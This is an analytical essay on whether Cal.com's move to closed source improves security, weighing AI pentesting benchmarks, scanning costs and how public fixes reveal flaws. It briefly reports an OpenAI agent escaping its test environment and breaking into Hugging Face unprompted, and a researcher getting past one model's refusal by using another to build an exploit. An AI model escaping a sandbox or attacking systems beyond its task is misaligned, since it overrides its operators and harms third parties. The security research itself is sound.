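MobileCyBench, a set of Android applications from Zhang and colleagues, is the only academic test that ran the same agents with and without source code. Five agents attacked 13 open-source applications. In one condition they had only the app as a phone user would download it, with the names in its code scrambled, and in the other they also had the source. Each agent had two attempts of up to two hours at each task, and succeeded if either attempt broke one of the application's security rules.

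| | Without source | With source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 36 of 125 | 41 of 125 | 1.14 |
| Attacks on the server | 10 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 1.40 |
| Attacks by another app on the phone | 26 of 65 | 27 of 65 | 1.04 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 12 | 17 | 1.42 |

The attacks on the server are closest to Cal.com's situation. The attacker has an ordinary account and has to do something the account should not allow. Without the source, all five agents broke into the same two applications, Audiobookshelf and wallabag. With the source, the agents had four more successes: two for GPT-5.5, one for GPT-5.6-Sol and one for Opus 5.

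Reading the source may not explain all four. Two of them used a flaw in ownCloud, a file-sharing product, that had been public since 2023. GPT-5.6-Sol read the public advisory during its run, and Opus 5 mentioned the flaw by its official number. Only the agents with the source had open internet access. Without the ownCloud cases, the server results are 10 successes without the source and 12 with it, a ratio of 1.2. The remaining difference comes entirely from GPT-5.5, which succeeded on Home Assistant and the notification service ntfy.

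Another feature of the test probably makes the ratio too low. The agents appear to have received the source code of the Android app but not of the server, which ran from a ready-made image. The app's closest equivalent at Cal.com is the browser code, but the company closed its server code. Agents given the server code in the test might have gained much more. Those with internet access could also have looked up the public server code, but the results don't show how much they relied on it.

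The samples are also small. Zhang and colleagues report a 28.8% success rate without the source (95% interval 14.4% to 46.2%), so a four-point rise could easily be chance. On Termux and OwnTracks, the agents did better without the source. Across all runs, the agents found seven vulnerabilities only with the source and two only without it. The two Claude agents had the same overall success rate in both conditions, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped many of their runs, so their results are weak evidence of what the models could have done with the code.

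Of the 61 successful runs without source, 15 included an attempt to look up public source code or version records online. The test network blocked every attempt. Someone attacking Cal.com would face no such block, and the company's older code is still public.

### Photoview and Fider

Two further comparisons used the same two real web applications, Photoview (a photo gallery) and Fider (a tool for collecting customer feedback). Escape, which sells an AI testing product called Cascade, ran it on both applications, with and without the source code.

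| Application | Findings without source | Findings with source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoview | 12 | 28 | 2.33 |
| Fider | 26 | 28 | 1.08 |
| Both | 38 | 56 | 1.47 |

The tool and the targets stayed the same, so this is one of the cleaner estimates of s for a web application. But the source more than doubled the findings on one application and barely changed them on the other, which shows how unreliable small samples can be. Escape reports an average gain of 32% in its internal tests, or an s of 1.32.

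Most of the extra findings were of medium or low severity. Escape says that testing without the source missed no high-severity flaws that the source would have revealed. If that were generally true, closing the code would do little to prevent the most serious attacks. But the claim rests on two applications and on Escape's own severity ratings, all of which were assigned by one person, according to its *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark*.

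In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, the security firm Doyensec had used the same two applications to compare Aikido's product, which reads the source code, with XBOW's, which tested from outside. A member of Doyensec's team checked every finding by hand. According to Aikido, which paid for the research, its product found 49 real vulnerabilities and XBOW's found 31 at the same price of $4,000. Aikido's product therefore found 1.58 times as many, but that ratio reflects every difference between the two products, not just access to the source code.

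The two products had only three findings in common. Aikido's product read the code but missed 28 of XBOW's 31 findings, so reading the code did not reveal everything an outsider could find. Cal.com cannot assume that scanning its private code will find the flaws that outside testers used to report.

The highest estimate also comes from Aikido. Brown, in *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting*, draws on more than 1,000 of the company's AI tests and says that those with source code found seven times as many high and critical vulnerabilities as those without it. The tests without source code were "greybox", meaning that the tester usually has login accounts but not the code, which is roughly the position of someone attacking Cal.com.

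The sevenfold figure supports Ahmad's 5 to 10 only if the tests were otherwise alike. Customers who hand over their code may have larger applications or buy more thorough tests, and the effort was probably unequal too. Brown reports 15 agent launches per finding with source and 31 without. If total findings also rose sevenfold, the tests with source used about 3.4 times as many launches. A better figure for equal effort is 31/15, or about 2.1. When Doyensec ran Aikido's and XBOW's products on the same applications, Aikido's found nine high or critical flaws and XBOW's found five, a ratio of 1.8.

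SANS, which trains security professionals, also reports many more critical and high-risk findings since its testers began using AI with source code. The flaws include missing permission checks in obscure parts of a product, where people may not look. This supports the view that s is above 1, but it doesn't separate the effect of having the source code from the effect of using AI.

### If the attacker already knew the flaw

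Source code mainly helps an attacker find a flaw. Exploiting the flaw is a separate task, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. They set up 70 web applications and services with publicly known vulnerabilities. An agent first had to identify the vulnerability by its official number. If it failed, the researchers told it the answer and let it try the attack.

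Their headline result is that agents succeeded up to 90% of the time when they had accurate information about the vulnerability, but found only about half of the vulnerabilities themselves. That contrast exaggerates the gap, because the 90% comes from runs in which the agent also had templates of working attacks. Five agents attempted 50 of the vulnerabilities under both conditions:

| | Identified the vulnerability | Carried out the attack |
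|---|---|---|
| Without templates | 48–58% | 48–66% |
| With templates | 84–90% | 62–90% |

Without templates, finding the flaw was only slightly harder than exploiting it. Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify a vulnerability but could exploit it once it knew what the vulnerability was. If all 51 come from the 250 attempts without templates, the agents would have succeeded in 91 attacks unaided and 142 when they knew the vulnerability, about 1.6 times as many.

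Telling an agent what the flaw is helps it more than giving it the code, because with the code it still has to find the flaw. On these targets, s would therefore probably be below 1.6. This limit does not apply to unknown flaws in a private application. The agents may have learned about these published vulnerabilities in training, and could match a product's name and version to a known problem. They couldn't do this for an unknown flaw in a booking service, so the code might help much more there.

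### Applications the models may already know

Nearly all these tests are biased toward a low s, because the models may have been trained on the applications' code. The XBOW suite is on GitHub, and XBOW's internal benchmark, MobileCyBench, and the Photoview and Fider tests all use open-source applications. An agent tested "without source" may therefore have memorized where an application keeps its permission checks, which would inflate its score.

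Researchers can only partly prevent memorization from affecting the results. Dhakal and colleagues put a new random flag in each application so that an agent couldn't pass by repeating a memorized one, but it could still use memorized information about how the task worked. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest using applications that weren't in the models' training data.

Dahiya and colleagues built something close to that. Their five new web applications, including a shop and a bank, contain 118 known flaws in total. Without the source code, general-purpose models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws, or 10% to 19% with a browser tool and a professional web-testing tool. These rates are low enough that s could in principle be 5 or more.

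Factors other than memory could also explain the difference between 8% on these applications and 92% on the XBOW suite. An agent passes an XBOW task by finding one way to the flag, while Dahiya and colleagues measured the share of all flaws that an agent found. The two tests also used different models. Agents given detailed testing procedures found more than half of the flaws in each category without source, so the low scores partly reflect a poor method. The researchers also develop specialised security models, which gives them a reason to emphasise the weakness of general ones. They did not give agents the source of these five applications, so s cannot be calculated from their results.

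The bias matters less for Cal.com than for a company whose code was always private, because Cal.com's code was public for years and current models have probably seen some of it. An outsider's agent attacking Cal.com today is in a similar position to the agents in these tests. It has no source to read but may have memorized some of an older version. A value of s that is too low for closed software in general may therefore be about right for Cal.com now, though it should become less accurate as the production code changes.

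### Twice the effort may not mean twice the time

The founders hoped to slow attackers down, but these tests mostly count successes within a fixed budget. If agents succeed on 14 server tasks with the source and 10 without it in two hours, the result doesn't show whether the other four would take an extra hour or an extra three months without the source.

Repeated runs give a rough idea of how much extra effort makes up for not having the source. Without it, Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 XBOW tasks on each of two passes. The two sets of tasks differed, so together the passes solved 81, or 16% more than one pass. If Hex's 20% gain from having the source is a relative increase, a second pass helped nearly as much. A pass through the whole suite cost Dhakal and colleagues about $28.

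So an s of about 1.2 on this suite may mean that an attacker needs roughly twice the effort without the source. Brown's figures of 31 and 15 agent launches per finding also suggest a factor of two. Neither estimate is strong, and their agreement could be a coincidence. But they show why s can understate the effect of closing the code when agents already find most of the flaws. In that case, the ratio of efforts, Anderson's λ, is better to use in the criterion for closing.

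But twice the effort doesn't have to take twice as long, because an attacker can run two agents at once. The extra cost is small compared with the value of a calendar database. The main disadvantage for the attacker is that more of the work happens on Cal.com's servers, where the company may notice it.

A better model can also make up for losing the source code. In June, XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 without source code outperformed GPT-5 with it. XBOW's first results for GPT-5.5 came about eight months after GPT-5's release, so on this benchmark, an attacker who lost the source but switched models would have been better off within that time. Cal.com can also use the better model, and can give it the source code.

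Extra effort may not uncover some flaws. With GPT-5.5, five of the 104 XBOW tasks remained unsolved after two passes. Repeated attempts could also keep missing a flaw like Cal.com's webhook flaw, because an outsider would at first see no sign that the attack had worked. Closing the code may help most in these cases, which an average s doesn't show.

### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent trying to pass a benchmark escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked it to attack the company. According to PentesterLab (2026), the agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that stores copies of downloadable packages.

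Researchers can't estimate s from a single break-in. Even with a complete record of what code the agent had read, they would need to know how it would have done without that code, or with the code if it had read none. The bug-bounty hunters' hackbot is better evidence that agents succeed without the source code, but nobody gave it the code and ran it on the same services, so the 126 bugs it found could be most of what it would have found with the code or only a small part.

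Field cases also leave out failures. A company has no reason to announce that an agent probed its service and found nothing, and often wouldn't know. Successful attacks without source show that closed code isn't safe, but they don't establish whether s is 1.1 or 10.

### What the measurements imply for closing the code

Closing the code meets the criterion when the staff do more than 1/(s − 1) hours of work for every hour of outside defenders' work that stops. The table applies this minimum to the main measurements.

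| Measurement | s | Cut in flaws attackers find | Staff hours needed per outside hour lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | 1.14 | 12% | 7.2 |
| Ahmad, if the 20% is relative | 1.20 | 17% | 5.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, attacks on the server | 1.40 | 29% | 2.5 |
| Escape, both applications | 1.47 | 32% | 2.1 |
| Brown, effort per finding | 2.07 | 52% | 0.9 |

For a service like Cal.com's, a reasonable estimate of s is 1.2 to 2, with 1.5 as a working figure. This is a judgement, because the tests differ too much to average meaningfully. The lower measurements should be adjusted upward somewhat because the models may have known the code and many of the tests were too easy. The best argument for a value above 2 is Brown's sevenfold figure, but it does not come from a matched comparison. No controlled test supports a value of 5 to 10 for a web application. However, none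 has used server code that the models could not have seen, so a value that high remains possible for software that was never public.

In the earlier example, closing the source code broke even at s = 1.25. The working figure of 1.5 is above that, but the lower end of the range is not.

The public copies of the code reduce the benefit further. In that example, closing the code still breaks even only if attackers can find fewer than 40% of the production service's flaws in Cal.diy or an old copy when s is 1.5, or fewer than 60% when s is 2. These limits may be slightly too strict, because if the measured s already reflects what models remember of public code, part of the same loss is counted twice. Even so, the benefit depends heavily on how thoroughly Cal.com rewrote its production code. If s is 1.5 and half of the flaws are still in public code, closing prevents only about 17% of attackers'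 discoveries.

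## Who looks for flaws once the code is closed

Closing the code slows outside attackers, but it also turns away people who would have reported flaws. Premise 5 holds only if the company gains more than it loses. Saffron argues in Discourse that it loses more, because attackers can keep studying the product from outside while only the company's team can read the code. He calls this "a reduction in defensive capacity". Strix wrote that closing the code "just removes the good eyeballs".

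Cal.com says it can look for flaws itself. It says it runs AI scanners on its private code, has people test the product by hand, and invites outside reports through a bug bounty. If AI now finds most flaws, it should matter little whether an employee or an outsider starts the scan.

### How Discourse scans its own code

More than 22,000 communities use Discourse's forum software. Saffron says that in each release cycle, the company checks it for flaws with an AI agent that works through hundreds of controllers, one at a time. A controller is the part of a web application that handles one group of requests, such as those for private messages.

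When a scan turns up a possible flaw, an agent has to prove it by writing a test that fails on a full working copy of Discourse. For example, to check whether any member can read other people's private messages, the test would log in as Ben, request Anna's messages and check that the server refuses. If the server returns them, the test fails and the flaw is real. A person looks at the flaw only after the test has confirmed it, often with a candidate fix already written.

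In April 2026, Discourse reported that its latest monthly release fixed 50 security issues found by scans with GPT-5.4. Its co-founder, Sam Saffron, doesn't say how serious they were. Each full scan takes several days and could cost $2,000 at retail prices, but only about $50 on a $200-a-month plan, because AI companies heavily subsidise their subscriptions. If one scan had found all 50 issues, the retail cost would be $40 per issue. The year before, Discourse had paid outside firms tens of thousands of dollars for scans that Saffron considers significantly worse.

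This is a good argument for scanning, but not for open source. Discourse's own staff run the scans, and every step would work just as well in a private repository, so Cal.com could use the same method and keep its code closed.

Saffron gives a reason to think an open company is more likely to look for flaws in its own code. Public code creates what he calls a "useful urgency", since the owner has to assume that strangers will examine it, while a closed company may feel safe because outsiders can't see its code. A closed company can scan just as hard, but by the criterion for closing, even a modest drop in its staff's effort can cancel the benefit of closing, and customers couldn't notice the drop.

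### What outsiders found

Saffron says that hundreds of outsiders have contributed security patches to Discourse over 13 years and that researchers in its bounty programme find real bugs, but he gives no count of outside findings to compare with the 50 that the staff found in a month. At a source advantage of 1.5, closing the code improves security if the outside work it drives away is less than half of the staff's own. If findings are a fair measure of work, Discourse would benefit from closing unless it lost more than 25 outside findings a month. The more a company scans its own code, the less it has to lose by closing, so Discourse is an awkward example for the critics.

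Vikunja is a better example. It is an open-source task manager that people can host themselves or use as a paid service, so it resembles Cal.com on a much smaller scale. Vikunja (2026) reported fixing 35 registered vulnerabilities in about six weeks and described a series of detailed reports from outside researchers who had probably used AI. The project has no investors and little money, so it would struggle to replace those researchers.

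One of the 35 flaws left password-reset links working after their first use, so anyone who got hold of an old link could take over the account. It had been in the public code since September 2021. A tester with an ordinary account could have found it without seeing the code, by requesting a reset link and using it twice, so Vikunja's maintainer overstates the point in saying that nobody outside could have caught it if the code had been closed. The flaw also supports the founders' complaint about volunteers, who had more than four years to notice it.

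Outsiders had also found flaws in Cal.com's code. Gecko found the sign-up flaw of January 2026, and HEAL Security credits the other account-takeover flaw that month to a researcher called jaydns, who reported it through Veri-Labs. Exploiting that second flaw took a single API call, and two-factor login didn't prevent it. OSV gives it the maximum severity score of 10. By the spring, Strix was sending further reports. At least three outside parties therefore reported flaws within about four months, and two of those flaws allowed account takeover. Cal.com has not said how many flaws its own staff found in that time, so nobody can tell which side of the criterion it falls on.

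Some of the people who looked for flaws in the open code may keep looking. Strix says its agents don't need the source code, and the bounty gives others a reason to try. But a researcher who used to scan the code will find fewer flaws without access to it, and may prefer a project that is still open.

Money seems to matter less than one might expect to people who look for flaws in software. curl is a free tool for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations, and until the end of January 2026 its project paid between $500 and $10,000 for each real vulnerability. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that after the payments stopped, reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate and a larger share of them were correct. This counts against the idea that defenders have little to gain from reading open code. However, finding a flaw in curl looks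 good on a CV and helps a security start-up advertise, and finding one in a scheduling tool does less for either purpose.

### The spending race

In mid-April, Breunig (2026) published *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, whose argument critics soon used against the closure. He started with a test in which AISI had AI models attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge), or about $12,500 at Mythos prices. The models were still making progress when the budget ran out.

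Breunig concluded that if more spending always finds more flaws, a defender has to spend more than attackers will on looking for them. He compared this to proof of work, the system in which cryptocurrency miners compete to do the most computation.

Companies that use the same open-source code can share the cost of searching it for flaws. Willison (2026) made this point about open-source libraries, and according to WhyOps, his was the top comment in the Hacker News discussion of Cal.com's move. If attackers spend $100,000 searching a library that a thousand companies depend on, those companies can match them for $100 each. A company that writes its own replacement in private has to find the flaws in it alone.

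Willison was writing about libraries, and the costs are different for an application with one main commercial user. Suppose attackers spend the same $100,000 looking for flaws in Cal.com. If the code is open, Cal.com has to pay most of the $100,000 needed to match them, because few others depend on the code for income. If the code is closed and s is 1.5, the attackers' $100,000 buys only as much searching as $67,000 would with the source, so Cal.com can match them for $67,000. Staying open is cheaper for Cal.com only if others would pay for more than a third of the searching. Companies that host the enterprise edition themselves are the most likely to pay, and Cal.com has invited them into the private repository anyway.

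Even for libraries, sharing the cost of security among users helps each of them less than it seems. Breunig points out that a widely used package is worth more to attackers, who will spend more on it. If a thousand users attract a thousand times the spending, each user's share of the security bill is as large as before. Users can also leave others to pay. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an Association for Computing Machinery paper on this problem. Most users of open source never pay for it. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million in 2024.

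The argument's starting point is also weaker than it looks. AISI measured how far a model gets through a network attack, where an agent with more tokens can continue to the next step. It did not measure how many new flaws a model finds in one codebase. More models have since completed the same test. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that by July AISI had counted four closed-weight models, the best of which succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and one open-weight model that succeeded once. These results confirm that such attacks are getting easier, but they do not show that searching code for flaws never reaches a limit.

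antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, thinks it does reach one. A miner who keeps computing is certain to hit a valid answer eventually. A model that reads the same code again and again runs out of new paths to explore, and after that only a more capable model will find more. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which requires seeing how several apparently harmless mistakes combine. In his own trials, weak models sometimes flagged one of the mistakes but never understood why it mattered. These were one person's trials on one flaw, so they don't settle the matter. If he is right, Cal.com should worry less about being outspent than about attackers getting a better model first.

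### Free scans for open projects

Open projects have a clear advantage in access to the best models. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which periodically scans selected open-source projects for free. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), it uses the company's strongest models, including Mythos. Maintainers apply by submitting a short file with the code's location, a contact and instructions for building a working copy for the agent to test. Anthropic favours important projects and sends the reports without human review. It received 116 applications within a day of the launch.

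*curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Stenberg explaining that Project Glasswing had already offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports such projects. The foundation has also announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. Glasswing's partners included makers of closed software, but those were large organisations that Anthropic had picked.

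Access to Mythos would matter much more to Cal.com than the saving on a $2,000 scan, because Pumfleet wanted the model and couldn't get it. By closing its code, Cal.com gave up a route to a tool it said it needed. However, OSS Scanner did not exist in April, and it is uncertain whether Anthropic would have accepted a scheduling app.

Web applications have benefited from this kind of help. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source projects on its own initiative. On 2 November, it listed 5,087 that it had reported to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). One in the chat platform Rocket.Chat let an attacker bypass login and gain an administrator's permissions. Another, in the publishing platform Ghost, let a stranger read anything in the database. Both flaws were critical, and both products are much more like Cal.com than an operating system is.

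Cal.com could still get some of this help by applying with Cal.diy, which is open source, and checking every report against its private code. The scans would not cover the enterprise features that Cal.com removed from Cal.diy, including the organisation sign-up code.

### The work of reading reports

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of only 629, or 12%, that maintainers had fixed. On many projects, a single volunteer has to read each report, decide whether it is right and write the fix.

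*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 vulnerability report to curl that included a convincing but fake record of a debugging session, naming a function that did not exist. About one in six reports to curl used to identify a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 Stenberg put the rate at one in 20 or 30. He ended the bounty because he thought people were submitting worthless reports in the hope of being paid.

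The quality of the reports then improved, but the maintainers' workload grew. In late May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, which he compared in his weekly email of 18 May 2026 to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Stenberg saw no sign of harm from the break, but said it was too early to be sure. Since 26 October, the maintainers have handled minor vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people will help.

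curl joined OSS Scanner at about the same time, and on 5 November the scanner sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the scanner's result of 5 out of 45 looks a little worse than it would have in spring. Still, if the findings stay this trivial, Stenberg may reconsider taking part.

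This partly favours closing the code. A closed company gets fewer reports from strangers and fewer duplicates, and it can decide when to scan and how many results to deal with that week, while an open project has to take reports as they come. That difference is probably the best support for Pumfleet's wish not to run a cybersecurity company.

But much of the work comes from AI scanning itself, because someone has to sort the real vulnerabilities from the ordinary bugs. Cal.com's engineers will have to do this too if the company scans its private code. Failing tests like Discourse's help, and a company can require them of its own scanner more easily than of a stranger. Cal.com also has paid engineers, unlike most open projects. Turning reports away does not remove the flaws. The 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November would have been in its code whether or not anyone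 had reported them.

### When scanners disagree

Pumfleet cited disagreement between AI scanners as a reason to close the code. The company has since said that Strix missed many flaws that other tools found.

curl's experience bears him out. Mythos found a single low-severity problem in its first scan of curl, as Stenberg noted in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that May. In October the project was about to release fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026). Some of the 22 may have been new, and other models had improved in the meantime. But anyone who had taken the clean Mythos scan as proof that curl was safe would have been wrong.

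Scanners also agree a good deal. Stenberg regularly receives duplicates so detailed that he thinks people could not have written them independently without AI. The amount of overlap is useful, because it gives a rough idea of how many flaws are left. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If scanner A finds *a* flaws, scanner B finds *b*, and *m* are in both lists, the estimated total is

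N ≈ a × b / m

| Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 40 | 30 | 4 | 300 | 234 |

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the scanners work independently. The estimate is too low if both scanners tend to find the same easy flaws, and too high if they search in different ways. Doyensec compared two products, one with the source code and one without. They found 49 and 31 flaws, with three in common, so the formula gives a total of about 500, which is hard to believe for two modest applications. The method works better for two scanners that both read the code, and Cal.com could apply it to the results it already has.

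In the first row, two scans have found most of the flaws, and a third or fourth would probably find most of the rest. Pumfleet's complaint would be a reason to buy more scans. In the second row, so many flaws remain that almost any new scanner, including an attacker's, will find some. No affordable number of scans would make the code safe soon, so hiding it in the meantime makes more sense. This is close to Anderson's case of a system with a huge number of rare flaws.

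So the complaint supports closing the code only if the overlap is small, and Pumfleet has not said how large it was. Cal.com should run several scanners either way. Outsiders used to provide some of that variety for free, using different tools and looking in different places, and the company now has to pay for it. Five scans a month at Discourse's retail price would cost $120,000 a year, about 1.2% of Cal.com's estimated revenue, not including the cost of fixing any flaws.

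## How public fixes give flaws away

Cal.com's founders worried about attackers who search open code for unknown flaws. When a project fixes a flaw in public, anyone can also see from the fix where the flaw was. The founders barely mentioned this related danger, though it may be a better reason to close the code.

Suppose Cal.com adds the missing ownership check to the function that fetches a booking. Anyone who compares the new code with the old can see that the old version never checked ownership, and every copy still running the old version has the flaw. Searching a large codebase for flaws can cost thousands of dollars, but someone reading a fix has only a few changed lines to understand, and the owner has already confirmed that the flaw is real. The danger lasts for the patch window, the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it.

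Attackers have always been able to read fixes, but it used to take skill and hours of work. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, argues that a language model can now explain a change in seconds. Maintainers sometimes buried a security fix among thousands of unrelated changed lines, which deterred human readers but probably won't deter attackers who use a model. On Hacker News, a programmer who had built a tool to watch for unannounced fixes wrote that models comparable to GPT-5.5 spot them quite reliably.

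A small test in jefftk's blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) supports this. He showed three models a Linux fix and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three recognised it. When they saw only the changed lines, one was sure it was a security patch, one thought it probably was, and one thought it probably wasn't. He ran each test once and included no harmless changes, so the results don't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

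### Madhavapeddy's case against embargoes

An embargo is an agreement among the few people who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a fix is ready. Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that AI agents have made embargoes ineffective.

Madhavapeddy's example is a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers, that let visitors read files outside the folder the server was meant to share. Someone found it with Claude Fable and reported it privately on 11 August 2026. Madhavapeddy opened a fix for public review on 14 August, and within about ten minutes his own website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw. CIRCL's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) dates the release to 20 August, so users had no finished update to install for six days after the fix became public. On 30 August,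 *CVE-2026-82481* in the Debian operating system's security tracker still listed all of Debian's cohttp versions as vulnerable.

Madhavapeddy also tested how much an attacker could do before the fix was public. He pointed an agent at the affected code and told it roughly what kind of problem to look for. Fable's safeguards blocked the request, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent produced a working exploit in under a minute. He concludes that a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten branch could now give an attacker enough of a hint.

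The evidence only partly supports the conclusion. The ten-minute figure comes from one website, and scanners have tried this well-known type of attack on web servers for years, so some of the requests might have come anyway. His agent also had the right code and the right type of flaw to look for, which is more information than a rumour. One Hacker News commenter suspected that an agent told to expect such a flaw might find one even if the rumour were invented.

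Madhavapeddy cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when given their official descriptions, and only one (7%) without them. Descriptions probably help newer models less, since those models find more flaws by themselves. In tests by Yu and colleagues, telling the model about the flaw led to only about 1.6 times as many successful attacks.

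Long embargoes are also weak because someone else may find the same flaw. jefftk describes how Hyunwoo Kim, a researcher, fixed a Linux flaw in public without mentioning its importance, while engineers on a closed list kept the details secret. Someone noticed the fix and published what it meant. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim. A maintainer who signs as Willy (2026) wrote on a security mailing list that "Embargoes now play against security". He now releases fixes straight away and leaves unneeded details out of the descriptions. This is a reason to fix flaws quickly, but a company that runs its own service can quickly install a fix before showing it to anyone.

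### How soon attackers exploit a known flaw

The most alarming statistic is a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, which Madhavapeddy takes from *M-Trends 2026*, the security firm Mandiant's report on break-ins it investigated in 2025. The mean was about 63 days in 2018–19. It is now negative because attackers exploited many flaws before a patch existed. Those attackers can't have learned of the flaws from the patches, so the statistic is poor evidence that public fixes are dangerous.

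*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives more useful figures. It covers 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploits.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked on or before the day of publication | 28.93% | 23.43% |
| Median time from publication to known attack | 120 days | 80 days |

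The median fell by a third, but the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, in line with Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025, while the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same six months. He also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI and could confirm attacks on only 14. He considers the danger real but overhyped. However, his data end in June, and an attack on a single small organisation may go unnoticed.

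Some attacks are much faster than the median. Madhavapeddy cites marimo, a programming tool that attackers tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. Attempts on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, began after 20 hours. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

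Garrity counts from the day a flaw's official record appears, but the fix may already have been public for some time. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, wrote on Hacker News that GitHub used to assign a record number in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks. Cal.com told self-hosters about the critical Next.js flaw on 7 December 2025, but OSV dates Cal.com's own record to 23 July 2026, 228 days later. An attack in January 2026 would count as before publication if measured from that record. Some of the attacks in the table's first row may therefore have come from people who had read a public fix.

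The data suggest that a determined attacker can be ready to attack within hours, but most flaws never attract one. A booking application that holds calendar tokens is more likely than most software to attract such an attacker.

### One fix, two users

Suppose a hairdresser uses a company's hosted booking service and a clinic runs its own copy of the same application. The company finishes a fix in private, installs it on its own servers, and publishes it two hours later. The clinic takes 43 days to install it. According to Tenable (2026), that is the median for organisations in Verizon's latest annual report on data breaches, up from 32 days previously.

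| Time since publication | Hairdresser | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours before | Receives the fix | Has the flaw, but outsiders can't see the fix |
| 0 | Already protected | Can see the fix, as can attackers |
| 10 minutes | Protected | Attacks could begin, as at Madhavapeddy's website |
| 9 hours | Protected | An attack as fast as the one on marimo arrives |
| 43 days | Protected | Installs the fix |

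The hairdresser's patch window is zero and the clinic's is 43 days, even though their software had the same flaw and the company did nothing wrong. A real clinic might patch sooner, but it would have to do so within nine hours to beat the attacker.

If the company published the fix before installing it, the hairdresser would be exposed too. Even Discourse, which can update its hosted sites within hours, would be too slow to stop an attacker who is ready to strike in ten minutes. But the company can avoid this by installing the fix first and then publishing it, so the danger from public fixes isn't by itself a reason to close the code of a hosted service.

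Closing the code gives hosted customers some further protection, because a public fix can also lead attackers to flaws that remain. Kim wrote the Linux fix because earlier fixes for a related flaw had been insufficient, and Madhavapeddy's agent found several problems close to the one in the report. Someone who sees Cal.com add an ownership check to one function might look for other functions that lack it, and the hosted service would have the same flaws. Cal.com could reduce this risk by searching for similar mistakes before it publishes each fix.

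Self-hosters therefore face most of the danger, and AI scanning increases it by producing more fixes. Vikunja had 35 fixes in about six weeks, or almost six a week. At that rate, a clinic that installed each fix separately would have to update its booking system nearly every working day.

### How Cal.diy gets its fixes

Most small clinics fall below the 30-user minimum for hosting Cal.com's enterprise edition, so the closure left them with Cal.diy.

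Before the closure, self-hosters ran much the same code as the hosted service and could get fixes from the company. In *Cal.com affected by CVE-2025-55182 and CVE-2025-66478*, Cal.com told them they could fix the Next.js flaw by moving to version 5.9.9, copying the change into their own code, or downloading a ready-made image of the application. The security firm IONIX reports that several groups exploited the underlying flaw, and gives a remediation deadline of 12 December, five days after the advisory. At the median pace of 43 days, a self-hoster would have finished patching in the second half of January.

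Cal.diy's users now depend on its maintainers and volunteers for fixes. According to the front page of *Cal.diy*, contributions go directly into the project. To update, a user stops the application, downloads the latest image, changes settings if necessary and restarts it. The front page doesn't give a timetable for security fixes or commit Cal.com to sharing its private ones. If Cal.com fixes a shared flaw without sharing the fix, attackers can't use the fix to discover the flaw, but they can still find it by scanning Cal.diy. Cal.diy's users would then be exposed to a flaw that Cal.com already knows how to fix.

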